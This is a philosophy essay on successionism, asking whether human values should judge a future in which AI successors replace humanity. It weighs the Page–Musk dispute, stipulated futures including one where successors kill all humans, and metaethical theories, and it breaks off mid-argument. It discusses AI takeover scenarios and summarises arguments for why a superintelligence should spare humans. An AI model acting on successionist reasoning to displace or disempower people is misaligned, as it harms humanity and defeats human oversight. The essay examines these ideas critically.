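# Should Human Values Be the Standard for Judging a Future Run by Other Intelligences?

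## The question and the distinctions it needs

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for other intelligences to replace humanity. A successor is an intelligence, usually an artificial one, that replaces humanity as the main shaper of the future. Whether a future run by successors would be a catastrophe or an improvement depends partly on unknown facts, such as whether machines can have experiences, and partly on the standard, meaning the values used to judge the outcome. Some philosophers and technologists would use human values, others would use an impartial standard or the successors' own values, and some deny that any standard is better justified than the others. Nobody has observed such a future, so people on all sides rely almost entirely on arguments.

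### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The best-known argument over this question was between Elon Musk and his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in 2015. According to a New York Times account relayed in IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans*, they were arguing about the threat from intelligent machines. Page expected that humans would merge with the machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", a variant of the word animal ethicists use for people who discount a being's interests merely because of its species.

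Accounts of the scene differ. Fortune (2023) reported that Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, sets it at a birthday party in 2013. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises Isaacson's version, in which Musk warned that AI systems without safeguards might replace humans entirely, and accepted Page's charge by saying that yes, he was pro-human. Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded, that the exchange happened in 2015. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he told the jury OpenAI exists because of that insult. Musk had an interest in telling it that way, since he accuses the company of betraying its founding purpose, so the details deserve some caution, but the disagreement is worth having whatever the two men said.

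Page and Musk seemed to disagree about whether to prefer humans, but that combines three questions: whose values set the standard, who applies it, and whose interests it protects. Page's insult was about interests, since he thought Musk refused to count digital beings. But his forecast that the best would win leaves open what standard defines "best". If it only means "whatever wins", bacteria might qualify. If it means more, someone has to say which values make a winner better than a loser.

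The three questions can have different answers. People who campaign against whaling act on human values to protect whales, so a human standard can protect non-humans. Someone who judges by human values may also find a world of flourishing machines splendid. A human judge can also apply an impartial standard. Page, himself a human, reportedly argued against giving humans any priority. An AI system could also judge by human values, which is roughly what companies hope for when they try to align their models with those values. So the fact that humans do all the judging today doesn't settle whether human values are the right standard.

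Some of the disagreement between Page and Musk may come from picturing different machines rather than from holding different values. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he at first saw an unbridgeable gap in values between the two sides, but then found he could write stories that put him on either one. In one story, AIs with recognisable hopes, art and political squabbles settle the galaxy, while humans stay on Earth or die out. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. A reader who accepts the first future and dreads the second is applying the same values to different facts.

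### Basic terms

*Good* and *bad* describe outcomes, while *right* and *wrong* describe acts. An act can be wrong even if its outcome is good. A man who murders his rich uncle and gives the inheritance to a hospital may leave the world better off, but most people would still condemn the murder. Likewise, it could be wrong for successors to seize power by force even if they then build something wonderful.

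The philosopher Émile Torres draws a related distinction between *Going Extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, and *Being Extinct*, the state of affairs afterwards. An asteroid could make Going Extinct dreadful without anybody having acted wrongly. People who agree about that can still disagree about whether Being Extinct is also bad, when no human is left to suffer from it.

A *partial standard* gives some beings extra weight because of their tie to the judge, as when a mother puts her own child first. An *impartial standard* gives no being extra weight for belonging to the judge's own group, but it can still rank some beings above others. Someone who ranks a creature with rich experiences above a creature with none is impartial as long as kinship plays no part in the ranking. An impartial judge could also prefer humans to their successors if humans had more of whatever matters.

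*Human values* are what humans actually care about. Some writers use the term for what humans would care about if they knew more and had more time to think, which could be quite different. *Welfare* is how well a life goes for the being who lives it.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and *moral anti-realism* is the view that none are. Both views are compatible with impartiality and with loyalty to one's own kind. For example, a realist can believe that parents really ought to favour their own children, and an anti-realist can care about every conscious being equally while admitting that this is a fact about her own concerns.

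*Evaluator-relative value* is value that an outcome has relative to a particular judge's position, so two judges can rank the same outcomes differently without either being mistaken. For example, two fathers at a school race each hope that their own daughter wins. On this view, each girl's win is better relative to her own father and worse relative to the other, and there may be nothing further for the fathers to settle.

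### Five futures

Arguments about succession often change several features at once, such as how humanity ends, what the successors are like, and how many there are. The five imagined futures below vary these separately.

| Future | What happens to humans | Who lives afterwards | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They continue | 10 billion people, each with welfare 50 | The baseline: what, if anything, the continuation of humanity is worth beyond the welfare of the people in it |
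| B | They choose to dwindle away | 100 billion conscious successors, each with welfare 80 | Whether more lives and better ones can make up for the end of humanity when nobody forces that end |
| C | The successors kill them all | The same successors as in B | Whether the way humanity ends changes the verdict on the future that follows |
| D | They choose to dwindle away | Highly capable successors that have no experiences | Whether intelligence and achievement are worth anything when nobody feels anything |
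| E | They choose to dwindle away | 1,000 billion conscious successors, each with welfare 5 | Whether a vast number of barely good lives can outweigh a smaller number of much better ones |

The numbers are stipulated. Using them means assuming that human and machine welfare can be measured on one scale, with positive numbers for lives worth living. Nobody knows how to build such a scale.

B and C contain the same successors living the same lives, so in Torres's terms the Being Extinct is the same and only the Going Extinct differs. Anyone who ranks B above C must object to the killing or to what it reveals about the killers. Alexander leans this way, since he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace humans by force. Future E has a hundred times as many lives as A, each going a tenth as well. In B, D and E humans dwindle by choice, so the wrong of killing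 does not arise. This assumption is generous, because a real decision of that kind would hardly be unanimous.

None of the five is a handover, in which AI systems receive authority over major decisions while humans go on living. However, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) found that many people in San Francisco consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes.

### Four answers

Those who would judge by human values start from the idea that nothing has value unless someone values it. As Sigal Samuel writes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), value is "always value to someone", and humans are valuable to humans. This settles where the standard comes from, but not which future is better. Someone whose deepest concern is for human children and human traditions will rank Future A above Future B. Someone who cares most about happiness, wherever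 it occurs, is also judging by a human value but may rank B higher.

On the impartial view, no species counts for more or less than another. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it now, and he asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further. Here too, the verdict depends on what the standard contains. An impartial judge who adds up welfare has a reason to prefer B to A, while one who puts rights first will condemn C in the same terms whether the killers are machines, aliens or other humans.

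A third possibility is to let the successors' own values decide, so that a future is good if the beings who live in it and run it would endorse it. Successionists can seem to hold this view. Samuel reports that they expect AIs might become humanity's moral superiors and therefore think it wrong to hold the machines to human values. But "moral superiors" is ambiguous. If the machines would only see more clearly what is good, they would be better judges, but the standard would still be impartial. The successors' values become the standard only if a future is good *because* they value it. This standard is hard to apply to Future D, since it is unclear whether a system without experiences values anything or merely pursues goals.

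The remaining answer is that no standard has special authority. Humans may rank A above B while the successors rank B above A, and no further fact shows that either side is mistaken. Evaluator-relative value is one way to make this answer precise. Someone who accepts it can still judge by human values and fight hard for them. Samuel, for example, denies that value comes from "some cosmic vantage point" and then takes the human side.

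### The debate in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. Consciousness and new forms of value matter to him, so not every powerful machine would qualify. Samuel, who attended, met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel over drinks that he could accept the end of humanity, because AIs were trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

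Samuel's evidence shows that employees of leading laboratories came to hear the case and that some of them accept it. That is not enough to support her conclusion that the view is not a fringe one, because an invited audience cannot show how common the view is among their colleagues, and she could quote only the keynote speakers by name. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

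Other reporting is consistent with this but gives no count. David A. Price wrote in the Wall Street Journal about "cheerful apocalyptics" in the technology industry, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. In an interview that Qureshi introduced on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jasmine Sun worried that safety policy will be hard to advance while prominent people in AI cannot agree that humans should stay in control. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view appeals to people who build a technology they believe is dangerous because a story in which they are the heroes and the future is good relieves the strain they feel. This explanation is plausible, but it has no bearing on whether the story is true, and humans who conclude that humans matter most could be suspected of similar motives.

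The meaning of "successionism" is disputed. Samuel's successionists believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir, that aligning AI with human values is wrong, and that humans should hand over the world even if they go extinct as a result. A person could reject most of this and still find Future B acceptable. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label obscures a larger group who want the successors to be humans who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Torres counts both groups as favouring extinction. Some members of the larger group say that ordinary humans could live on alongside the new beings, but Torres answers that powerful posthumans would have no reason to keep a useless species that consumes resources. This prediction assumes that posthumans would not care about humans for their own sake. But Torres is right that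 a successor need not be a machine built from scratch. If enhanced people displaced everyone else, the same question about standards would arise.

Even Musk's position has become hard to place. He wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in 2025 that it increasingly looked as if they were. Ginevra Davis, who traces these posts in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, explains that a bootloader is a small program that starts a computer, prepares it for the main program and then goes inactive, though it is not necessarily deleted. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for such a bootloader. Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reproduces the post and the reaction of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that the richest man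 in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described him as recasting his old warning while keeping his concerns about safety. Musk did not say what becomes of the bootloader, so the post is consistent both with Marcus's reading and with a future in which humans survive in a marginal role. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that he told a podcast on 1 December that he wanted both humanity and AI to thrive.

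## What "destructive" means, and whether it depends on the observer

Calling an event destructive combines a description, that something has ceased to exist, with an evaluation, that it was worth keeping. A surgeon who cuts out a tumour kills living tissue, but nobody calls her destructive, because the tumour wasn't worth keeping. People do call someone who burns a Vermeer destructive, because they value the painting.

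Humanity ceases to exist in Futures B, C and D. A human and a successor would both accept this, even if they argued about whether these futures are destructive. They may disagree about whether humanity was worth keeping, or agree that it was but disagree about whether what followed made up for the loss.

### A natural case: the rise of oxygen

Around 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the Earth's atmosphere. It came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and give off oxygen as waste. Much of the life around them did not use oxygen, and the gas poisoned many of these organisms by reacting with molecules in their cells. Microbes leave few fossils, so nobody knows how many kinds died out. Some survived in mud and other places that oxygen doesn't reach, and their descendants still live there. Other microbes evolved ways to burn food with oxygen, which yields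 far more energy, and this helped make animals possible more than a billion years later.

People can agree on all of this chemistry and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Someone who thinks only conscious experience matters will say that nothing of value died, since microbes presumably feel nothing. Someone who values every form of life for its own sake will see a great loss, which the animals may or may not outweigh. Humans are inclined to approve, but they descend from the organisms that benefited and would approve of almost anything that had led to them.

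### Could a physical measure settle it?

Entropy is the usual candidate for a physical quantity that could separate destruction from creation without relying on anyone's values. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter asking future AI systems to spare humanity, mentions theories on which life is a battle against entropy. Physicists define entropy as S = k log W, where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale. The same atoms can be arranged in vastly more ways as ash and smoke than as a book, so burning a book raises entropy.

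But almost everything that happens raises total entropy, including a child growing up or an author writing the book. Looking only at the entropy of the thing in question doesn't help either, because when a pond freezes solid, the entropy of the water falls even though the fish die.

Complexity looks more promising, since a rainforest is more complex than a car park, but different measures of complexity rank things differently. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of an object. Random static scores highest, because no program much shorter than the static itself can print it, and the rubble of a cathedral may well score higher than the cathedral. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed another measure, logical depth, which is roughly how long such a short program takes to run. Static scores low on it and living things probably score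 high. But anyone who prefers Bennett's measure because it ranks living things above static is already making a value judgment.

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure complexity, they would need a separate judgment that more of it is better. A patient with three infections contains more kinds of organism than a healthy one, but is not better off. The machines in Future D feel nothing, so even if they were the most complex objects in the galaxy, people would still disagree about whether their complexity was worth anything. Someone who already values complexity can use measurements to find out which future has more of it, but her reason for valuing it has to come from somewhere else. A moral realist can accept all this and still hold that some evaluations are true whatever anyone thinks.

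### "Bad for" and "bad from a viewpoint"

Chocolate is bad for dogs. This is a relation between chocolate and dogs, and it holds whether or not anybody is watching. Similarly, a killing is ordinarily bad for its victim because it takes away the rest of a life worth living. It is no less bad for her if the killer enjoys it and there are no witnesses. The phrase "bad for humans" identifies humans as the ones harmed, without referring to anyone who judges the harm.

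"Bad from Y's viewpoint" does bring in a judge, but the phrase can also mean only that something is bad for Y's interests. The legal philosopher Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, imagines that Jones's hated uncle dies on the verge of discovering a cure for Alzheimer's disease and leaves Jones a fortune. People might call the death good from Jones's point of view, but they would only mean that it served his interests. Jones himself, thinking dispassionately, could admit that it was terrible. Fletcher, in *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*, also separates what is good for a person from what she believes to be good and from what she has reason to favour. A mother who gives her daughter a kidney may have every reason to do it and believe that it is good, although the operation is bad for her health.

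According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Value Theory*, things can be good or bad even for something that isn't sentient. In this sense, oxygen was bad for the anaerobes, even though they had no viewpoint.

Saying that the end of humanity would be "bad only from the human viewpoint" could mean that only humans would be harmed. That is a claim about who gets hurt, and its truth doesn't depend on who is judging. In Future C, the successors kill billions of people, and this is bad for those people even if every successor celebrates it.

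Future B is harder because it doesn't obviously have any victims. The last humans might be lonely or grieve that nobody will continue their work, but they chose this and they live out their lives. The children they never have can't miss anything, because they never exist. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that when people call something simply good, they mean it is good for someone they haven't mentioned. If she was right, anyone who calls Future B a loss has to identify someone for whom it is a loss. To call it a loss even if nobody is worse off, they would have to reject Foot's view or find another sense of "bad".

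### Sen's evaluator-relative value

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offered such a sense in a 1982 article, "Rights and Agency", which introduced the idea of evaluator-relative value. He meant a judgment of this kind to be more than a report of the evaluator's interests or tastes.

Regan explains the proposal using a function that assigns a value to each state of the world. In an evaluator-neutral theory, everyone ought to maximize a single function, V(s). In an evaluator-relative theory, each person i has a separate function, V<sub>i</sub>(s). Jones's function might give extra weight to the welfare of his own children, and Smith's to the welfare of his. If Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg, the value of the world falls further on Jones's function than on Smith's, and neither father is mistaken.

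The idea is attractive partly because it fits a common moral belief that a single function cannot easily accommodate. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, illustrates the problem with three men. Most people think that Franz ought not to commit a murder even if this would prevent two others, one by Hans and one by Jens. But if murders are equally bad whoever commits them, two are worse than one, and someone who judges only by outcomes should tell Franz to commit the murder. Treating Franz's murders as especially bad doesn't help, because then Hans and Jens ought to commit murder to stop Franz. If each man instead has his own ranking, in which his own murders are the worst, then all three ought to refrain.

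Sen illustrated this with Othello, who strangled his wife Desdemona. Othello cannot look at her death as a stranger could, because he is her husband and her killer. On Sen's view, this changes the moral value of what happened, as judged from Othello's position.

Sen did not think that this turned values into matters of taste. He developed the point as a theory of *positional objectivity*, which is also the title of his 1993 article. A claim is positionally objective if other people in the same position would arrive at it too. *Objectivity and Position* (Sen, 1992) gives the example that the moon looks small from the Earth. This claim is about how things look from a position, but it isn't peculiar to one person's mind, because anyone standing on the Earth can check it. It also doesn't conflict with the moon's mass or with how large the moon looked to Neil Armstrong. Sen thought that people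 could sometimes compare many positions and combine them into a *trans-positional* view, but he warned that such a view might not always exist.

Sen's test creates a difficulty for the claim that the loss of humanity is bad from the human position. He considers a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men, where people come to believe that women lack the skills. Sen denies that this belief is objective from the position of living there, because a person can live in that society and reject it. By the same reasoning, being human doesn't commit anyone to ranking Future A above Future B. Musk and the AI company researcher who told Sigal Samuel that he could accept the end of humanity are both human, yet they disagree. Everyone in the position would agree if it were narrowed to that of a human who loves human traditions above everything else, but that description already contains the verdict.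 Sen points out that almost any observation becomes positionally objective once the position includes enough of the observer's psychology.

### Objections to Sen

To support his proposal, Sen compared values to the beauty of Mount Everest, which can correctly be judged beautiful from five miles to the south and not beautiful from five miles to the east. Regan accepts this about mountains but denies that values work in the same way. Different patterns of light reach the two viewers of Everest, so they see different things before either makes a judgement, whereas Jones and Smith know the same facts about the same broken leg. No "moral light" reaches Jones and misses Smith, and Regan can find no other explanation of how both could be right if one calls the accident terrible and the other calls it minor. He finds it easier to understand the claim that Jones *ought to care more* than Smith does.

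Regan also asks why Jones should act on the value that things have from Jones's position. Jones can say with equal truth that Tommy's broken leg is terrible from the position of Tommy's father and not so bad from the position of a stranger. If the two positions have equal standing, "because this one is mine" only describes where Jones is. Regan admits that this argument is weaker than some of his others, and his own view is open to the same demand for a further reason, since someone could ask why she should promote the neutral good. But he is right that an evaluator-neutral theory leaves one fewer question to answer, because it has only one position to act on.

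His practical objection applies to humans and successors. Suppose that Jones can give either 2 units of some benefit to his own child or 3 to Smith's, and that Smith has the same choice between his own child and Jones's. If each father counts his own child double, each gives his own child 2, because he values that at 4 and values 3 for the other child at only 3. Each child then gets 2, although both could have had 3, and by each father's own reckoning the result is worse than if both had ignored family ties. Humans and successors who each favoured their own kind could also both end up worse off by their own standards. This gives them a motive to make enforceable agreements where they can, but it doesn't show that either side is wrong about what it values.

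Schroeder objects that nobody has explained what "good relative to Jones" means. It can't mean "good for Jones", since Sen's followers want to use it to explain why people should sometimes sacrifice their own interests for their families. If it is a technical term for whatever ranking would give the right answers about how to act, then the word "good" adds nothing to its meaning. To illustrate, Schroeder invents a theory on which everyone ought to bring about as much as possible of what is "orange-relative-to" them. People find this baffling, but they have been told as much about "orange-relative-to" as about "good-relative-to". The theory that uses "good" seems more attractive only because readers already know the ordinary word.

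Schroeder's complaint, applied to succession, is that "destructive relative to humans" could mean several things that are clearer when said directly, such as that the event harms humans, that humans disapprove of it, or that humans have reason to prevent it. Anyone who means something more has to explain what it is. In *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (1997) offers a way to keep much of what Sen wanted. He argues that evaluator relativity belongs in the theory of practical reasoning, which concerns what people have reason to do, and not in the theory of value. If he is right, a human and a successor could agree about how good Future B is even though only the human had a special reason to protect humanity. Musk could then be loyal to humans without claiming that the universe is better with humans in it.

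### Visitors from space

*Moral relativism* goes further than Sen did. It is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to some framework, such as an agreement among the members of a group. Gilbert Harman defended a version in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), comparing moral judgements to judgements of size. An animal can be large for a chihuahua but small for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without a comparison.

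Harman imagined intelligent visitors from space who care nothing for human life or happiness. For them, the fact that an action would injure a human is no reason to avoid it. Harman thought it would be odd to say that these visitors *ought* not to attack, or that it would be wrong of them, because such judgements assume that the attacker has reasons to hold back. But his relativism covers only what he called "inner judgments", which assume that the person judged shares certain reasons with the speaker. So even if he was right, people could still regard the visitors as dreadful enemies, fight them, and destroy them if necessary.

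Many people will find his conclusion hard to accept, because they would say it is wrong to kill people for convenience, whoever does it and whatever the killer cares about. Simon Blackburn's theory that moral judgements express attitudes lets them say this without assuming that moral facts exist independently of minds. In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn considered the claim that it would be right to kick dogs if people had different feelings about it. Someone who disapproves of cruelty can picture a world where everybody enjoys kicking dogs, and she will condemn what happens there because she objects to the dogs' pain. The people there would approve, but she is judging their world by her own attitudes. On this account, values come from human attitudes, but "cruelty is wrong" does not become false in places where people like cruelty.

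A human who follows Blackburn can therefore say without qualification that the visitors act wrongly. But the visitors can use the same method. If they have attitudes of their own, they can judge the defence of Earth by those attitudes and call it wrong in every possible world. Blackburn's theory allows the human to assert that the visitors are mistaken, but it doesn't give her an argument that they would have to accept. Moral realists think more is possible, because they believe in a standard that binds both sides.

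### From "only to some observers" to neutrality

People sometimes argue from the fact that observers would disagree about succession to the conclusion that nobody should take sides. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans would regard the end of humanity as destructive, but other observers might not.
2. So it would be destructive only relative to some observers.
3. So it would not really be bad.
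4. So everybody, humans included, should be neutral about whether it happens.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because people can disagree about something that isn't relative, such as whether smoking causes cancer. Step 2 also leaves out the victims. If the end of humanity involves killing people, it is bad for them whatever observers think. And on Blackburn's theory, values can come from attitudes without their truth varying from one observer to another.

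But suppose step 2 is true and all badness is relative to someone. Then "really bad" in step 3 must mean bad independently of anyone, and nothing is bad in that sense, not even torture. Nothing is really good or really neutral in that sense either. A car's speed is also always relative to something, usually the road, but it still gives a pedestrian good reason to get out of the way.

Step 4 contains the word "should", so it needs a standard to support it. If no standard has special authority, neither does the one that recommends neutrality. The premise that all standards are relative therefore doesn't show that humans should weigh their own survival as a distant stranger would. Someone who wants them to do so needs to argue for it separately, for example by defending an impartial standard.

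Part of the argument survives. A human who accepts step 2 can't tell the successors that they have made an error any intelligent being would recognise. He can only say that he opposes them, and perhaps try to change what they care about. By the same reasoning, the fact that humans value humanity doesn't imply that every rational being ought to regret humanity's end.

### The last man

All these cases include someone who can judge. In a 1973 paper, the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, described a case in which the last observer is about to disappear. The last man to survive the collapse of the world sets about killing every animal and plant he can, as painlessly as possible. Routley thought the core principle of mainstream Western ethics was that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man doesn't break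 this principle, because there are no other people to harm. Routley thought the man's actions were obviously wrong anyway, and concluded that ethics needed a new principle to cover the natural world.

Two things complicate the case. The animals are victims, so one can condemn the last man for what he does to them and still think that nothing is bad unless it has a victim. One can also condemn him as a vandal, which is a judgement of his character. To remove both complications, suppose that only plants are left, that the man has died peacefully, and that lightning then starts a fire which burns the last forest down to bare rock. Nobody has acted wrongly and nobody suffers, so it is much less obvious that the fire is bad. Some people will still say it is. They should be wary of this thought experiment, because they have to picture the unseen forest to consider it, and they may be responding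 to the pleasure of the picture.

If they stand by their answer, they need not accept that value can exist without a valuer. People who write wills care about events they will not live to see. Similarly, someone alive today can value a forest that will burn after all observers have gone, and can call the fire bad because of what she values now. Samuel's remark that value is "always value to someone" could mean that a thing has value only while somebody is there to value it, or that it has value if somebody, somewhere, values it. The forest fire is a loss only on the second reading. A person considering Future D today can likewise judge it to be empty, even if nobody is left in that future to mind the emptiness.

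### The same futures, judged by four judges

The table applies four sets of values to Futures A to D. The human wants humanity to continue, and the successor values its own kind. The impartial counter adds up the welfare of every human and successor in each future. The defender of wild nature cares about forests, seas and wild animals for their own sake.

| Future | The human | The successor | The counter of welfare | The defender of wild nature |
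|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: humans continue | The best of the four | A loss, since its own kind never flourishes | 500 billion units: good, but far behind B | Poor, if 10 billion people go on clearing land for farms |
| B: humans dwindle by choice, happy successors follow | A loss, though nobody was wronged | The best: its kind flourishes and took nothing by force | 8,000 billion units: the best | Good if the successors leave the forests alone, terrible if they cover them with machines |
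| C: the same successors, after killing all humans | A loss and a mass murder | A good future, perhaps with a shameful beginning | At least 7,500 billion units, even after subtracting everything in A | As in B, unless the killing also damaged other life |
| D: humans dwindle by choice, successors feel nothing | A loss with nothing to set against it | No verdict, if valuing requires experience | Zero: the worst | As in B, since wild animals can thrive beside machines that feel nothing |

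All four judges agree about what ceases to exist in each future. They also agree that the killing in C is bad for the humans killed, though the counter thinks the successors' welfare outweighs it. The defender of wild nature can't give a firm verdict, because the descriptions of the futures leave out the facts that matter most to her. A counter who included wild animals would need those facts too, and might no longer put D at zero.

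The table also contains two kinds of disagreement. The human and the successor differ in position, since each belongs to one of the two groups, so Sen's theory could cover their rankings. The person who counts welfare and the person who defends wild nature might have no such difference in position; they could be sisters who grew up in the same house. Regan objects that it would be arbitrary for a theory to require Jones to value wilderness and Smith to ignore it when nothing about the two men explains the difference. If he is right, the sisters cannot settle their disagreement by saying that each future is good relative to one of them and bad relative to the other. They disagree about what matters, and unless relativism is true, at least one of them is wrong.

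### How successors might judge humanity

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a sentient artificial superintelligence, meaning a conscious AI far more capable than humans, might evaluate humanity, which made it. He begins with an analogy. If aliens who had seen all of Earth's broadcasts were due to land in 2040, people might want to improve their behaviour before then.

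Van Belle proposes eight principles that such a being might hold, and says he has no empirical evidence for them. One, which he calls "recurprocity", is that a being should treat weaker beings as it hopes a stronger one will treat it. A superintelligence might follow this principle because it expects a successor of its own. Another is a precautionary rule against mistreating anything that might be sentient, like the one people now apply to octopuses and lobsters. He also has high confidence in a principle that beings give their own kind priority over less sentient ones, which would put humans roughly where humans have put other animals. He has little confidence that morality improves as sentience increases, or that the machines would feel any loyalty to humans as their parents.

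These principles conflict. A superintelligence that gave priority to its own kind would be as partial as Musk admits to being, and a human who defends partiality would find it hard to object on principle. He could still resist it, as Harman's humans resist the visitors. A human who wants protection under the precautionary rule has to explain why humans run factory farms. Chakrabarti concedes in the letter that humans have not always treated weaker life forms well, and calls humanity a work in progress.

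Most of Chakrabarti's arguments don't depend on what humanity is worth. The letter, an update of a 2023 appeal by James Miller and others, advises a powerful AI to spare humans in its own interest. The AI might be in a simulation that its makers are using to test it. It might one day meet aliens who will judge it by how it treated its creators. It might build machines of its own, which would learn from its example whether to get rid of their makers. Sparing humans would also preserve its options, and is probably easier than trying to recreate them later. These prudential reasons would apply equally to a worthless species that happened to be useful, and they would lapse if the AI became certain that it was safe. Chakrabarti does suggest that humans may be the only beings in the known universe that generate meaning, apart perhaps from the AI itself, but this gives the AI a reason to spare them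 only if it values meaning.

Van Belle goes further towards a standard that belongs to the successors. He grades humanity in a sample scorecard on how much it helped bring about superintelligence. Humanity gets its highest mark for investing money, and poor marks for the quality of its data and the purposes it uses AI systems for. By this standard, a chip factory could earn humanity more credit than a symphony. A superintelligence might well think this way, just as humans tend to be grateful to cyanobacteria for oxygen. But that view would reflect the superintelligence's position, and humans would need a further reason to adopt the scorecard as their own standard.

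Van Belle also hopes that successors might value humans for experiences that machines cannot reproduce, such as falling in love or enjoying a meal. But being valued is different from doing well. He notes that some people value sharks for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horns. A superintelligence that treasured human heartbreak might keep a few thousand people in captivity and arrange for their hearts to be broken. Humanity would be valuable to the superintelligence, but the arrangement would still be bad for the humans.

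## Metaethical arguments: is there a standard beyond human values?

If a superintelligence kept humans captive because it treasured their heartbreak, almost every human would hate what it was doing. Whether it would also be making a mistake depends on what, if anything, makes moral claims true. That question belongs to metaethics, which studies the status of moral claims rather than particular moral problems.

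One disagreement is enough to compare the main theories. A human ranks Future A, in which humanity continues, above Future B, in which humans choose to dwindle away and happier successors follow. One of those successors ranks B above A, though both know all the ordinary facts about the two futures. The question for each theory is whether either of them is wrong.

### Sidgwick and the point of view of the universe

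Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher and moral realist, would have answered that at most one of them is right. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that careful reflection reveals a few self-evident moral truths, much as it reveals the axioms of geometry. One of these is that the good of any individual matters no more than the good of any other "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. The phrase refers to the judgement a person reaches once she stops giving extra weight to her own place in the universe.

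If realism is true, human values are roughly like human beliefs about the age of the Earth. People have to start from them, and they may be accurate, but they don't make anything true. The same is true of a successor's values. The successor could be the one that is wrong about Future B, and if so, its greater intelligence wouldn't make it right.

Sidgwick also believed that only desirable consciousness is good in itself, which would give him a reason to prefer B to A and to think Future D worthless. But that is a separate claim, and other realists reject it. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that people have duties of gratitude and duties to keep promises, and that these don't reduce to a duty to produce as much good as possible. A realist like Ross could believe that humans truly owe something special to other humans, so a standard beyond human values might still be partial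 to humans.

Sidgwick could not entirely get rid of partiality. He found no argument that would force an egoist to care about anyone else's happiness, since the difference between one individual and another is real, and a person may reasonably think it matters that some happiness is hers. This troubled him so much that he ended the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* with the word "failure". But his concession to egoism offers little help to someone loyal to humanity. A person who would die for her species but give up nothing for happier successors is neither an egoist nor impartial, and Sidgwick had no fundamental principle that fits her.

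### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth tried to keep an impartial standard without relying on self-evident truths. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), he proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine every experience, and is consistent. She is also disinterested and dispassionate, meaning that she has no interests or emotions directed at particular people or groups. In other respects, she is a normal person.

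An ideal observer could not prefer humans for being her own kind, but she could still like friendship, jokes or curiosity in any being. She might therefore mourn humanity if its successors had none of these, though she would lose that reason to mourn if they had all of them.

The word "normal" is a problem because Firth was thinking of humans, and a normal human may react differently from a normal successor even when both are calm, unbiased and fully informed. If the observer has to be humanlike, human values are part of the definition of "right", and the successor who prefers B is wrong only because an idealised human would disapprove. If the observer can be any kind of being, ideal observers may disagree, and neither ranking would then be correct because Firth's definition requires that *any* ideal observer would approve. Richard Brandt raised a similar objection in 1955 about humans alone,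 arguing that two people could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently.

Firth's theory does imply that people today are poorly placed to judge Future B. A good judge would have to imagine the successors' experiences as vividly as her own, and nobody knows what those experiences would be like or whether the successors would have any.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street thinks that realists cannot explain how humans would have come to know the moral truths they believe in. Her argument, in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), goes as follows:

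1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. People who felt they had reason to protect their children and return favours left more descendants than people who didn't.
2. Realists have to say how truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes are related to the pressures of natural selection.
3. Suppose there is no relation. Then selection pushed human values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if they had ended up close to it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
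4. Suppose instead that our ancestors survived because they grasped truths about value. This is a scientific hypothesis, and it has a simpler rival. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, whether or not it was true that they *ought* to care for them.
5. So realists must either accept that human value judgements are probably far off the mark or defend a poor piece of science.

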